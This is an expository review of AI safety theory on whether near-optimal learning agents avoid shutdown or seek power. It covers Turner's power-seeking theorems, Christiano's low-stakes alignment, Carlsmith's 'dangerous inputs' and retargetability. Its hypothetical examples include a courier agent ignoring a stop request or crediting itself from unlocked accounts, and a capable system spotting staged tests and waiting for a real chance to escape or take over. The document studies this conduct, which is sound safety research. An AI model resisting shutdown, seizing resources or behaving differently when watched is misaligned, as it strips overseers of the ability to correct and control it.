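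This is the extreme form of the stalling in Kakade and Langford's two-state example. Suppose the river courier has never practiced on the high street and would get lost there. Switching to the high street would lower its reward, so no small adjustment helps. The courier would be just as stuck if the river flooded every other day and it lost half its parcels. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a policy with little remaining pressure to change must be near-optimal, but only if its visits adequately cover the states that an optimal policy would visit. They also prove that plain gradient methods can't avoid this dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients.

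One variant, the natural policy gradient, avoids the coefficient when it uses exact values for every action in every state. When it approximates those values, the coefficient generally returns, multiplied by the approximation error. The exception is when a modest number of shared features perfectly describes the values of all states, because training then has to cover the features rather than each state.

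Starting episodes in neglected states helps less when the objective is the long-run average. Arda and Eryilmaz explain that under discounting, every state with some starting probability always keeps some weight. The long-run average gives no weight to where the agent started, so no starting distribution can keep the coefficient low.

An infinite coefficient provides no guarantee of this type, but the agent may still behave well and predictably in unvisited states. A courier that has learned to obey shouted requests may well obey a hand signal it has never seen, though that expectation depends on how it learned, not on its average score.

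### When average performance is enough

Average performance is all that matters in low-stakes situations, which *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines as those where people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then let the system act, see where it goes wrong, and retrain it on what happened. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses add up to much. The low-stakes condition is demanding because it requires that no AI system be able to corrupt its training or seize resources faster than developers can respond.

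The formal version uses three quantities. D is the most that a single decision can change expected utility, assuming that the system behaves as intended from then on. The latency, k, is the delay before the system has learned from a decision, counted in further decisions. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times

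D × k × √T

With D = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant, the limit on the shortfall after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is a million, or 0.01 per decision. The limit per decision keeps shrinking, but it is proportional to D. If one decision can do a billion units of damage, the limit is a billion times higher, which is too high to be reassuring.

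In Christiano's argument, as in the performance difference lemma, the total shortfall is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, each measured on the assumption that later decisions are good. But Christiano's losses are in units of what people care about, because he supposes for the sake of argument that the developers have a perfect training objective. He wants to isolate the problem of finding a good objective.

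If the stakes were low and ignoring the stop request only annoyed the operator, the developers could penalize the courier's first few refusals and soon retrain it to comply. But if ignoring the request can kill a child, the first refusal may cause a death before the developers can retrain the courier.

This argument faces several objections, some of which Christiano raises himself. The √T limit has been proven for the standard training method only on convex problems, which have no false optima where training can get stuck, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano replies that failing to find the best system should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, but this is a heuristic argument, not a proof. Retraining also requires people to recognize mistakes. Christiano warns that even in a world where every large change took thousands of small steps, AI could make things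 steadily worse if nobody understood the individual steps.

Buhl and colleagues, who base their safety case on the low-stakes condition, add a term for errors that training never removes. If a fraction ε′ of decisions remains wrong, the limit becomes roughly D × k × √T + D × ε′ × T. The second term grows in proportion to T. With ε′ = 0.01 and the earlier figures, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, and beyond that the second is larger. Buhl and colleagues argue that a carefully isolated research agent could meet the low-stakes condition, but expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't.

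A more basic objection is that a good average can include a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that online learning theory usually aims for average regret to shrink toward zero, which implicitly assumes that no mistake is irreparable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The average chance per round tends to zero, but the probability of surviving T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which is 1 percent after 99 rounds. The paper therefore requires the total probability of a catastrophe, beyond what a human mentor would have risked, to approach zero.

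They show that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps consulting the mentor at a constant rate. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can succeed while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the approach to settings in which actions permanently change the agent's surroundings. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. A courier that abstained in this way would pull over whenever it met something new. This is sensible if pulling over is always safe, but it might not be safe on a level crossing.

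### Dangerous inputs

The opposite of Christiano's case is a decision where the first mistake may be irreversible. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance of succeeding at "rogue" behavior, such as escaping its developers' control or taking over. "Input" here means the system's entire situation, not just the text it receives. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test only on safe inputs but need good behavior on dangerous ones, and a full loss of control would leave them no second attempt.

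Developers deliberately keep the frequency of dangerous inputs in training at zero, which makes the lemma's mismatch coefficient infinite. Kakade's remedy of starting more episodes in the important states is unavailable, because nobody should train a system by giving it a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith adds that fewer inputs are safe as systems become more capable. For example, a conversation is a safe test for a weak system but perhaps not for one that is extremely good at manipulation.

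Staging a fake opportunity would largely solve the problem if it worked, but Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on it, because a system more capable than its testers may recognize the fake and wait for a real one. Good behavior on safe inputs is also weaker evidence if the system is trying to mislead its developers.

Carlsmith raises the main counterarguments himself. People often trust behavior they have never tested. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. The moon landing also succeeded without a rehearsal of the full event. And some unfamiliar inputs are easy to handle correctly. Suppose a system has learned in training not to press a button that would give it more computing power, and then meets fans of the Miami Dolphins football team for the first time. Developers could exclude fans of three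 other teams from training, then check that the system leaves the button alone with them too. Success would be strong evidence that it will do the same with Dolphins fans, provided that it wasn't hiding its intentions.

The analogy is weaker where it matters most, because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting other fans, but a system's first real chance to seize power may differ from every safe test in ways that affect its decision. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

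Some dangerous inputs may be less of a problem than the definition suggests. Carlsmith notes that a laboratory might be able to monitor only some of a large set of otherwise indistinguishable tasks, so that the unmonitored ones are dangerous and the others safe. Because a policy can't respond differently to situations it can't tell apart, its behavior on the monitored tasks is direct evidence about its behavior on the rest, and the coefficient for these inputs is finite.

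In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safety doesn't require perfect generalization. A system has to behave acceptably only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. It can fail on others, or behave oddly without seeking power, and still cause no catastrophe. He compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human. He accepts that a system able to destroy the world would need to be far more reliable. He also suggests that if a few copies of a system went rogue on strange inputs, people could use the many well-behaved copies to deal with them. That would work if the failures were scattered, but copies facing the same kind of opportunity would tend to fail together if the failures had a common cause.

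## What the power-seeking theorems predict and how much error they tolerate

A near-optimal agent tends to do what its reward favors, so the argument also needs premise 3, the claim that most goals favor avoiding shutdown. The main support for this premise comes from the 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues, who define power, compare the options that different actions leave open, and then count the reward functions that favor each action.

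### Power as average optimal value

Their main example can be pictured as a small building, with the courier as the agent. The courier starts at a fork, where it can switch itself off for good or go through a door on the left or the right. Each door locks behind it and leads to a lobby with two rooms. On the right, the courier can settle in either room or move between them. On the left, it can settle in only one room, because it has to leave the other at the next step. Each place, including the switched-off state, has its own reward.

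In this framework, an option is a visitation distribution that some policy produces. Once switched off, the courier has one option. From the left room where it can settle, it has two: staying or alternating. From a room on the right, it has three: staying, alternating, or moving to the other room and staying there. Alternating on the right is never better than staying in the better of the two rooms, so we can ignore it when applying the theorems.

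Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by averaging V*(s) over many reward functions. They subtract the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The switched-off state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A room on the right has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left room has power of about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because the courier can collect the reward of the second room there only every other step.

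These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If they all gave 1 for being switched off and 0 for everything else, the switched-off state would have the most power. A theorem about "most" goals therefore requires a comparison that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution of reward functions.

### Counting reward functions

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions within orbits. An orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made from a given one by reassigning its values among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with three final outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0. For the courier, these outcomes could be switching off, returning to the depot and driving to a charging station. Switching off is best in two of the six ways to assign the values, and staying on is best in the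 other four. The split is the same for any three different numbers.

Most environments have more structure than three final outcomes, so Turner and colleagues look for a copy of one set of options inside another. One set contains a copy of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the second into an option in the first. In the building, swapping each place on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every left-hand option into a right-hand one. The right side also has an extra option, because the courier can stay in a room there but would have to leave that room's counterpart on the left.

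The proof that more reward functions favor the right then takes three steps.

1. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired places. Whatever the courier could earn on the left, it can now earn on the right. What it can now earn on the left is no more than it could previously earn on the right. Going right is therefore strictly better.
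3. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors the left has its own partner in the same orbit that favors the right.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit in which the right side can tie but never lose. "Most" here guarantees only that the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that a larger number of such swaps guarantees a larger majority. If n suitable swaps each turn a reward function that favors the smaller set into a different one that favors the larger set, then at least n times as many reward functions favor the larger set. For a courier with k final outcomes besides shutdown, we can swap shutdown's reward with that of each other outcome, so at least k/(k + 1) of the reward functions with a strict preference favor staying on.

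The most widely applicable result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their long-run average reward. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the theorem compares the places where it could stay forever. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of these places when others are available. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But shutdown is permanent, so a robot that tends not to end up there must tend not to enter it. In the building example, with independent uniform rewards, switching off is optimal for about 24 percent of reward functions.

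### Which environments qualify

The proofs require a neat correspondence between sets of options, which real environments may not have. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries behind their result for all discount rates "hard-to-satisfy". In the building, if the right-hand lobby took two steps to cross instead of one, its options would have different discounted visits, and no swap would turn the left-hand options into right-hand ones.

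The average-reward theorem avoids this problem because it ignores travel time, but random events can still prevent it from applying. Turner and colleagues use it to show that optimal policies in Pac-Man tend to avoid immediate death, treating each "game over" screen as a final state. In that setup, the player can reach particular later screens with certainty. If a ghost moved at random, no policy could guarantee any particular later screen, so a certain death now would have no exact counterpart among the player's other options. Real environments involve a lot of chance, so it is unclear how many of them the theorem covers.

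Turner and colleagues reply that many reinforcement learning environments have the necessary symmetries because they consist of similar parts, such as a set of nearly identical rooms. They also consider irreversible forks reasonably common, and shutdown automatically creates one because a switched-off agent can't reach any other state. They accept that irregular randomness can break the correspondence, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

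The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion can hold where the theorem does not apply. Suppose that whenever the courier heads for the depot or the charging station, it has a 10 percent chance of breaking down and ending up switched off. It can't reach either destination with certainty, so the required correspondence fails. But heading for the depot now earns, on average, 0.9 times the depot's reward plus 0.1 times the reward for being switched off. This average is higher than the reward for being switched off exactly when the depot's reward is. The same is true of the charging station, so two-thirds of reward functions still favor trying to stay on.

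Chance can also remove the tendency altogether. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. One action gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the first action's lottery into one of the second action's, so the second action offers strictly more options. But an agent chooses the second action only if it prefers B to A, which is no more likely than preferring A to B.

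The count also depends on how the modeler divides outcomes into states. Thorstad points out that replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states would shift the count in favor of entering that network. The theorems are therefore most informative when the states in the model correspond to outcomes that an agent could plausibly value differently.

### What the count leaves out

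Turner and colleagues define the probability that an action is optimal at a given state as the probability that a randomly drawn reward function has an optimal policy that takes that action there. This definition doesn't depend on how often the agent reaches the state. So for an agent that is optimal in every state, the theorems apply equally to a request that comes once in 100,000 episodes and one that comes every morning.

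The count also doesn't measure how strongly each reward function favors one action. A reward function under which staying on is worth 0.501 and switching off 0.500 counts the same as one under which they are worth 1 and 0. Dividing every reward by 100 makes every action gap 100 times smaller but doesn't change the count.

Power does reflect the size of rewards, and it can disagree with the count of reward functions that favor an action. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move to a state that leads to three final destinations, or straight to one that leads to only two of them. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the first state has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. But moving to the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the destination that the second can't reach has the highest reward. That destination adds enough reward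 on average to raise the first state's power, although most reward functions favor one of the other two.

A perfectly optimal agent chooses the best option, however small its advantage, but a small preference may have no effect on the choices of an agent that makes errors.

### How error weakens the prediction

The obvious way to allow for error is to replace optimal policies with policies that are near-optimal in every state. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) did this by limiting the loss per time step to ε. He proved that if one action has strictly more power than another and is strictly more likely to be optimal, both advantages remain for some ε above 0. He warned that this ε "may be extremely small" and did not consider the results very interesting in practice.

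Part of the result allows a sizable error. Turner showed that an agent within ε of optimal gets at most ε less out of a state than the state's full power. In the building, a room on the right has a power of 2/3 and the switched-off state has 1/2, so the room still offers the agent more power for any ε below the difference, 1/6. But this concerns what the agent could achieve in each place, not which way it goes at the fork.

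Suppose an agent can shut down or pick one of k alternatives, and all k + 1 rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Tarsney suggests using this distribution to estimate probabilities but leaves the calculation to future work. Let S be the reward for shutting down and M the reward of the best alternative. Suppose also that the agent doesn't choose at random and that the reward of its choice must be within ε of the larger of S and M.

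The agent must avoid shutdown if M exceeds S by more than ε. For a particular value m of M, above ε, this has probability m − ε. Averaging over all values of M gives

share that must avoid shutdown = k/(k + 1) − ε + ε^(k+1)/(k + 1)

The agent must accept shutdown if S exceeds every alternative by more than ε. For a particular value s of S, above ε, each alternative falls low enough with probability s − ε, and all k of them do so with probability (s − ε)^k. Averaging over S gives

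share that must accept shutdown = (1 − ε)^(k+1)/(k + 1)

For all other reward functions, the agent may do either.

| Alternatives (k) | Allowed loss (ε) | Must avoid shutdown | Must accept shutdown | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 80% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 40% | about 0.01% | 60% |

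At ε = 0, the shares match the k/(k + 1) that the counting theorem guarantees. A small error lowers the share that must avoid shutdown by almost exactly ε, so an error of 1 percent of the reward range lowers it by about one percentage point. For a choice that comes up in every episode, near-optimality therefore supports nearly the same prediction as optimality.

Larger errors weaken the prediction without reversing it. With two alternatives, reward functions that require avoidance outnumber those that require acceptance by 2 to 1 at ε = 0, about 2.3 to 1 at ε = 0.1 and 5 to 1 at ε = 0.5. The ratio grows with ε, but it applies to fewer reward functions. When ε reaches 1, the agent may do anything under any reward function. Turner proved more generally that every policy is near-optimal once the allowed loss per step equals the whole range of rewards.

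How often the agent avoids shutdown then depends heavily on what it does when either choice is acceptable. With two alternatives and ε = 0.5, an agent that shuts down whenever its allowance permits would avoid shutdown for 21 percent of reward functions, while one that stays on whenever its allowance permits would avoid it for 96 percent, even though both satisfy the same standard. Turner's theorems concern only whether some near-optimal policy takes the power-seeking action, and he notes that an agent may seek power less often than they suggest if, for example, it has a particular rule for breaking ties.

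For an agent that chooses at random, "must avoid" means only that it avoids shutdown with a probability that depends on the size of the gap.

### Rare choices

So far, ε has been the loss allowed at the choice. An average regret of at most ε guarantees only that this loss is at most ε/p, where p is the chance of facing the choice in an episode. Replacing ε with ε/p in the formulas shows how much of the prediction still holds when only average regret is bounded. The table assumes an average regret of at most 0.01.

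| How often the choice arises | Allowed loss at the choice | Must avoid / must accept, k = 2 | Must avoid / must accept, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 0.01 | 66% / 32% | 89% / 9% |
| 1 episode in 10 | 0.1 | 57% / 24% | 80% / 3.5% |
| 1 episode in 50 | 0.5 | 21% / 4% | 40% / about 0.01% |
| 1 episode in 100, or fewer | 1 or more | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The prediction disappears once the choice is as rare as the permitted regret, and the courier's stop request is a thousand times rarer than that. Adding alternatives to shutdown doesn't restore the prediction. With a million alternatives, the courier would have a reason to stay on under almost every reward function, but it could still shut down under all of them without exceeding the permitted regret.

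To get back to the 57 and 24 percent in the second row, an evaluator would need to know that the courier's regret was at most 0.000001, which means that all its mistakes together lose no more than one parcel per million episodes.

A zero in the table doesn't mean that the agent will comply, because the average score leaves both choices open.

The prediction also holds again if the rare choice matters much more to the agent than an ordinary episode does. If the rewards at that choice range from 0 to L instead of 0 to 1, the allowed loss as a fraction of the range is ε/(pL). For the courier with ε = 0.01 and L = 10,000, this fraction is 0.1, and the shares for k = 2 are again 57 and 24 percent. So the theorems could help predict a near-optimal agent's rare decisions if its largest action gaps occur in those states.

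### Whether the largest gaps are in the rarest states

We can expect large gaps there partly because many of the choices the theorems cover are irreversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.01. By the same logic, the courier loses less than 2 in total reward from a wrong turn it can undo at the next step, whereas it can lose as much as 99 from permanent shutdown. Large losses therefore come from one-way moves or from long runs of smaller errors. An agent also gets little practice at a one-way move, since it can make the same one only once per episode.

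Tarsney gives another reason, based on a more general model. His agents face decision trees instead of MDPs and maximize the expected utility of the final outcome. He assumes little about their goals, only that every way of reassigning utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks which kinds of power such a randomly generated agent would tend to choose.

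What the theorems predict depends on what having more power means. If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another does, plus some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney notes that real choices rarely fit either description, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. A near-certain preference can also be slight. If extra computing power raised an agent's chance of success at any task from 50 to 50.1 percent, nearly every agent would want it, but the gain would be at most 0.001 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. An agent with an allowed loss of 0.01 could therefore decline the extra computing power.

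Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. His proof compares two ways of influencing a lottery, which work as follows when there are four outcomes.

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- The agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

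An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers to rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position more agents prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

This difference also changes how much error the shutdown prediction can tolerate. Suppose there are nine alternatives to shutdown, and an agent values one of the ten outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. If the valued outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, 90 percent of such agents must avoid shutdown and 10 percent must accept it. Every wrong choice loses 1 unit of value, so these figures hold for any allowed loss below 1. Now suppose the agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Only the 10 percent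 of agents for whom shutdown is the bad outcome must avoid it. The other 90 percent can accept or avoid shutdown and still be perfectly optimal, because eight alternatives are just as good as shutdown. The independent uniform rewards in the tables lie between these extremes.

Tarsney expects power to predict behavior best for agents with a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility. Even so, an agent may not seek power if it already expects an outcome it likes very much, or if seeking power would require giving up too much. In a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for near-absolute control, he thinks the usefulness of power may be a relatively poor guide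 to what agents will do.

An opportunity for near-absolute power would presumably be extremely rare, and on a utility scale from 0 to 1, no action gap is large enough to make up for that rarity. With 99 possible outcomes and independent uniform utilities, absolute power yields an average utility of 0.99, while having no influence over the outcome yields 0.5, a difference of 0.49. If the opportunity came once in 100,000 episodes, passing it up would reduce average utility per episode by about 0.000005.

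However, Tarsney's scale runs from the worst possible outcome to the best, and an agent's everyday work may cover only a tiny part of it. This was true of the courier that found the depot's accounts unlocked, which could credit itself with 10,000 times the reward of an ordinary episode. By contrast, a courier that can earn at most 1 per episode, and doesn't count later episodes, would lose at most 0.00001 per episode on average by leaving the accounts alone.

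The gap therefore grows with the opportunity if the objective keeps rewarding more of something or extends far into the future, but not if an agent can almost fully satisfy the objective with ordinary work.

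## Whether power-seeking tendencies depend on optimality

The 2021 theorems are about perfectly optimal agents, and their predictions weaken when a near-optimal agent faces a rare choice. Something other than optimality might still cause power-seeking. Turner first argued that optimal agents are the right place to start, and later that optimality was never essential.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

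In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He said the optimal "policy" for a human would probably include being born with enormous knowledge, from which we learn nothing about how real people behave. In an environment as complex as the real world, an optimal policy would need infinite computing power. Ngo compared such policies to a cheat sheet, which gives the right answers without the skill a real agent would need to find them. He also denied that we need to understand the optimum first, saying that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but was sure that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

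Ngo also thought that the path training takes toward the optimum mattered. A highly intelligent agent without goals would probably develop power-seeking subgoals if it were trained on a random reward function. A randomly initialized neural network would more likely get stuck early, at a policy that no small change improves, and never form anything like a goal.

Turner replied that developers often use training algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous at the optimum but safe before reaching it should have a strong argument. He added that it makes sense to begin with optimal behavior because it is easier to analyze than near-optimal behavior.

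Turner conceded that the convergence proofs are for tabular algorithms, which store a separate value for every state and which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo answered that almost none of the interesting guarantees hold once a neural network has to estimate values for many states at once.

Turner's better argument does not depend on convergence. He could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that shutdown is bad for most goals, a superintelligent agent can see it too. This argument requires competence only at the decision in question, but it also assumes that the agent has a goal and works out how to achieve it. Ngo's last objection was to that assumption. Agents pursue whatever goals they learned in training, which may look very different from reward functions.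 Neural networks might, for example, readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to calculate consequences.

Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made Turner's own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, not about optimal policies for a reward function. He has also said that the 2021 paper mistakenly treated reward as a trained agent's goal. He thinks its 2022 sequel makes this mistake to a lesser degree and is more likely to apply to real systems. In a footnote to the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes a network during training and so affects how it generalizes, but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

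### Retargetability

The sequel replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter, such as a list of utilities for the possible outcomes, and returns the probability that the agent picks an outcome from a given set. In their main example, Pac-Man can be killed by a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits, which he can reach only by staying alive.

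A procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation that turns every parameter setting under which A is more likely than B into one under which B is more likely than A. A stronger result requires n such permutations that produce only allowed settings, with no two permutations ever producing the same setting. The proof then works as it does for optimal agents, by counting settings within an orbit. If N settings in the orbit favor A, the n permutations turn them into nN different settings that favor B.

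For an optimal Pac-Man with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, n is 2, because death can swap utilities with either fruit. He survives under four of the six assignments, as the courier stayed on under four of six with the same numbers.

The count doesn't depend on Pac-Man choosing well. The table gives his probability of surviving under several other rules. Each column covers two of the six assignments, since the remaining utilities can go to the fruits in either order.

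| Rule for choosing an outcome | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest utility | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Usually a high utility (probability proportional to e^utility) | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Any outcome, at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Any outcome worth at least 3, at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always death | 0% | 0% | 0% |

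All of these rules except the last are retargetable. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives under as many assignments of utilities as one that tries to do well. The random chooser qualifies trivially because it never favors death. The agent that always dies is not retargetable because changing the utilities doesn't affect what it does. A system that only imitates human demonstrations is similar, since it copies them whatever utilities anyone specifies.

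The random chooser picks an outcome at random and then competently brings it about. This differs from acting at random, since an agent playing Pac-Man by pressing random buttons would soon die. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference by contrasting driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random.

It also matters whether the parameter applies to outcomes or to immediate actions. Suppose an agent has five possible moves and only one, climbing down a ladder, keeps it alive. If it takes the move with the highest immediate reward, it will die under most assignments of reward to moves. If it chooses among the outcomes it could reach later, and most of those require it to be alive, it will usually climb down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over immediate actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

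Thorstad argues that such counts are relevant to a particular agent only if it could easily have ended up with other values, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

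Turner thinks that the more ways designers have to get an agent's objective wrong, the more likely they are to have done so. Whether Turner or Thorstad is right depends on how firmly training fixes the agent's values. Thorstad's reply seems strongest for choices on which the agent has had plenty of feedback. He would extend it further, because he expects a superintelligent agent to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity even if its moral learning is far from perfect. But if a stop request never came up in training, the designers had no chance to correct a mistake directly.

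### Near-optimal agents as satisficers

The fifth rule in the table describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives under the two assignments where death is worth 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it chooses between them at random. Two assignments therefore favor survival, none favors death and four are ties, which the theorem permits.

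An agent that is near-optimal on average is a satisficer with a high threshold, since its policy earns at least V*(ρ) − ε. But Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking result doesn't necessarily apply to the agents in premise 1. They prove it for satisficers that choose uniformly at random among acceptable options, and near-optimality doesn't determine how an agent chooses among them.

In the earlier example, the courier chooses between switching off, the depot and the charging station, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If this choice comes up in at most one in 1,000 episodes, even the worst option lowers the average reward per episode by at most 0.01, so all three are acceptable with ε = 0.01. A courier that picks one at random stays on two-thirds of the time, whatever the rewards are. A courier that switches off whenever the threshold allows always switches off, like the Pac-Man that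 always dies, and one that stays on whenever the threshold allows always stays on. All three couriers are near-optimal on average. The random courier's tendency to stay on comes entirely from giving each option an equal chance, not from its goal.

When the choice comes up in every episode, the threshold rules out everything except the best option, so all three couriers behave identically and stay on under four of the six assignments. At intermediate frequencies, a habit of complying can reverse this tendency to stay on. If the choice comes up once in 700 episodes, the courier can give up as much as 7 when it arises. A courier that switches off whenever the threshold allows will then do so if switching off is worth 10 or 5, which is the case in four of the six assignments.

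There is no reason to expect training to choose evenly among acceptable policies. The policy it finds depends on factors such as the network's design, its initial weights and the order of its experience, so the theorem for random satisficers is little help in predicting which habit a trained courier would have.

### A learner that cannot leave the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to learning algorithms using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. Leaving the first room counts as power-seeking because it makes many more endings possible.

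They first consider an ideal planner that maximizes the reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000. A player that leaves the first room can reach far more screens by then than one that stays, so the planner leaves under the great majority of reward functions. They also consider simpler rewards that assign a fixed value to each kind of item the player is carrying at the end. A player that stays can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. At least three times as many of these reward functions lead the planner to leave as to stay.

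Real learning algorithms have to discover these possibilities. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to earn its first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key. DQN, an early algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, explores by occasionally acting at random, and it still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar situations reached 14 or 15 of the 24 rooms.

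DQN never gets the key, so it never receives any reward for an item. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it would learn the same behavior whether the key was worth 5 points and the sword 2, or the reverse. Rearranging the item rewards could not get it out of the first room, so it is not retargetable away from there.

An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, will train a player to stay in the first room with the key only if the key is worth more than the sword. Otherwise, it will train the player to fetch the sword. So if the player stays, swapping the two rewards makes the player leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, to be even more retargetable.

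From this they speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to many different outcomes. In 2022, they wrote that existing reinforcement learning agents posed no danger because the agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions in the real world, not because they lacked the incentive. This limitation stops providing safety as agents become more capable.

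### Retargetability at the rare choice

The reason DQN failed also applies to rare states. Turner and Tadepalli note that if an agent never finds its way out of the first room, rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns. Likewise, if the courier never meets a stop request in training, its policy will be the same whether the reward for complying is 0 or a million.

A procedure can therefore be highly retargetable in common situations and not at all retargetable in a rare one. Suppose the courier learns to drive to whichever of ten addresses gives the most reward. Rearranging the ten rewards reliably changes where it goes. If we then swap the highest reward with the reward for switching off, which the courier has never tried, it learns in training that its usual address no longer gives much reward and switches to the next best. But it gets no information that switching off is now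 the best option. When an operator asks it to stop, its response depends on behavior it learned in other situations. Whether it complies or refuses, it may do the same under every reward function.

To apply the theorem to the stop request, we would have to show that changing the training reward changes the courier's response to that request. Planning could create this link even if the courier has never practiced responding to such requests, as long as it understands what switching off would lead to and compares outcomes when the request arrives. The same counting argument works even if the courier knows only some of the things it could do, provided that the outcomes it knows how to reach by staying on contain enough copies of those it could reach by switching off.

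A planner compares outcomes by its own goal, which may differ from the training reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would instill different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, developers could retarget an agent's choices in rare situations by shaping the goals it forms in common ones. Whether this works depends on which goals are compatible with the agent's training and which of them it learns.

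### What the finite-time conjecture needs

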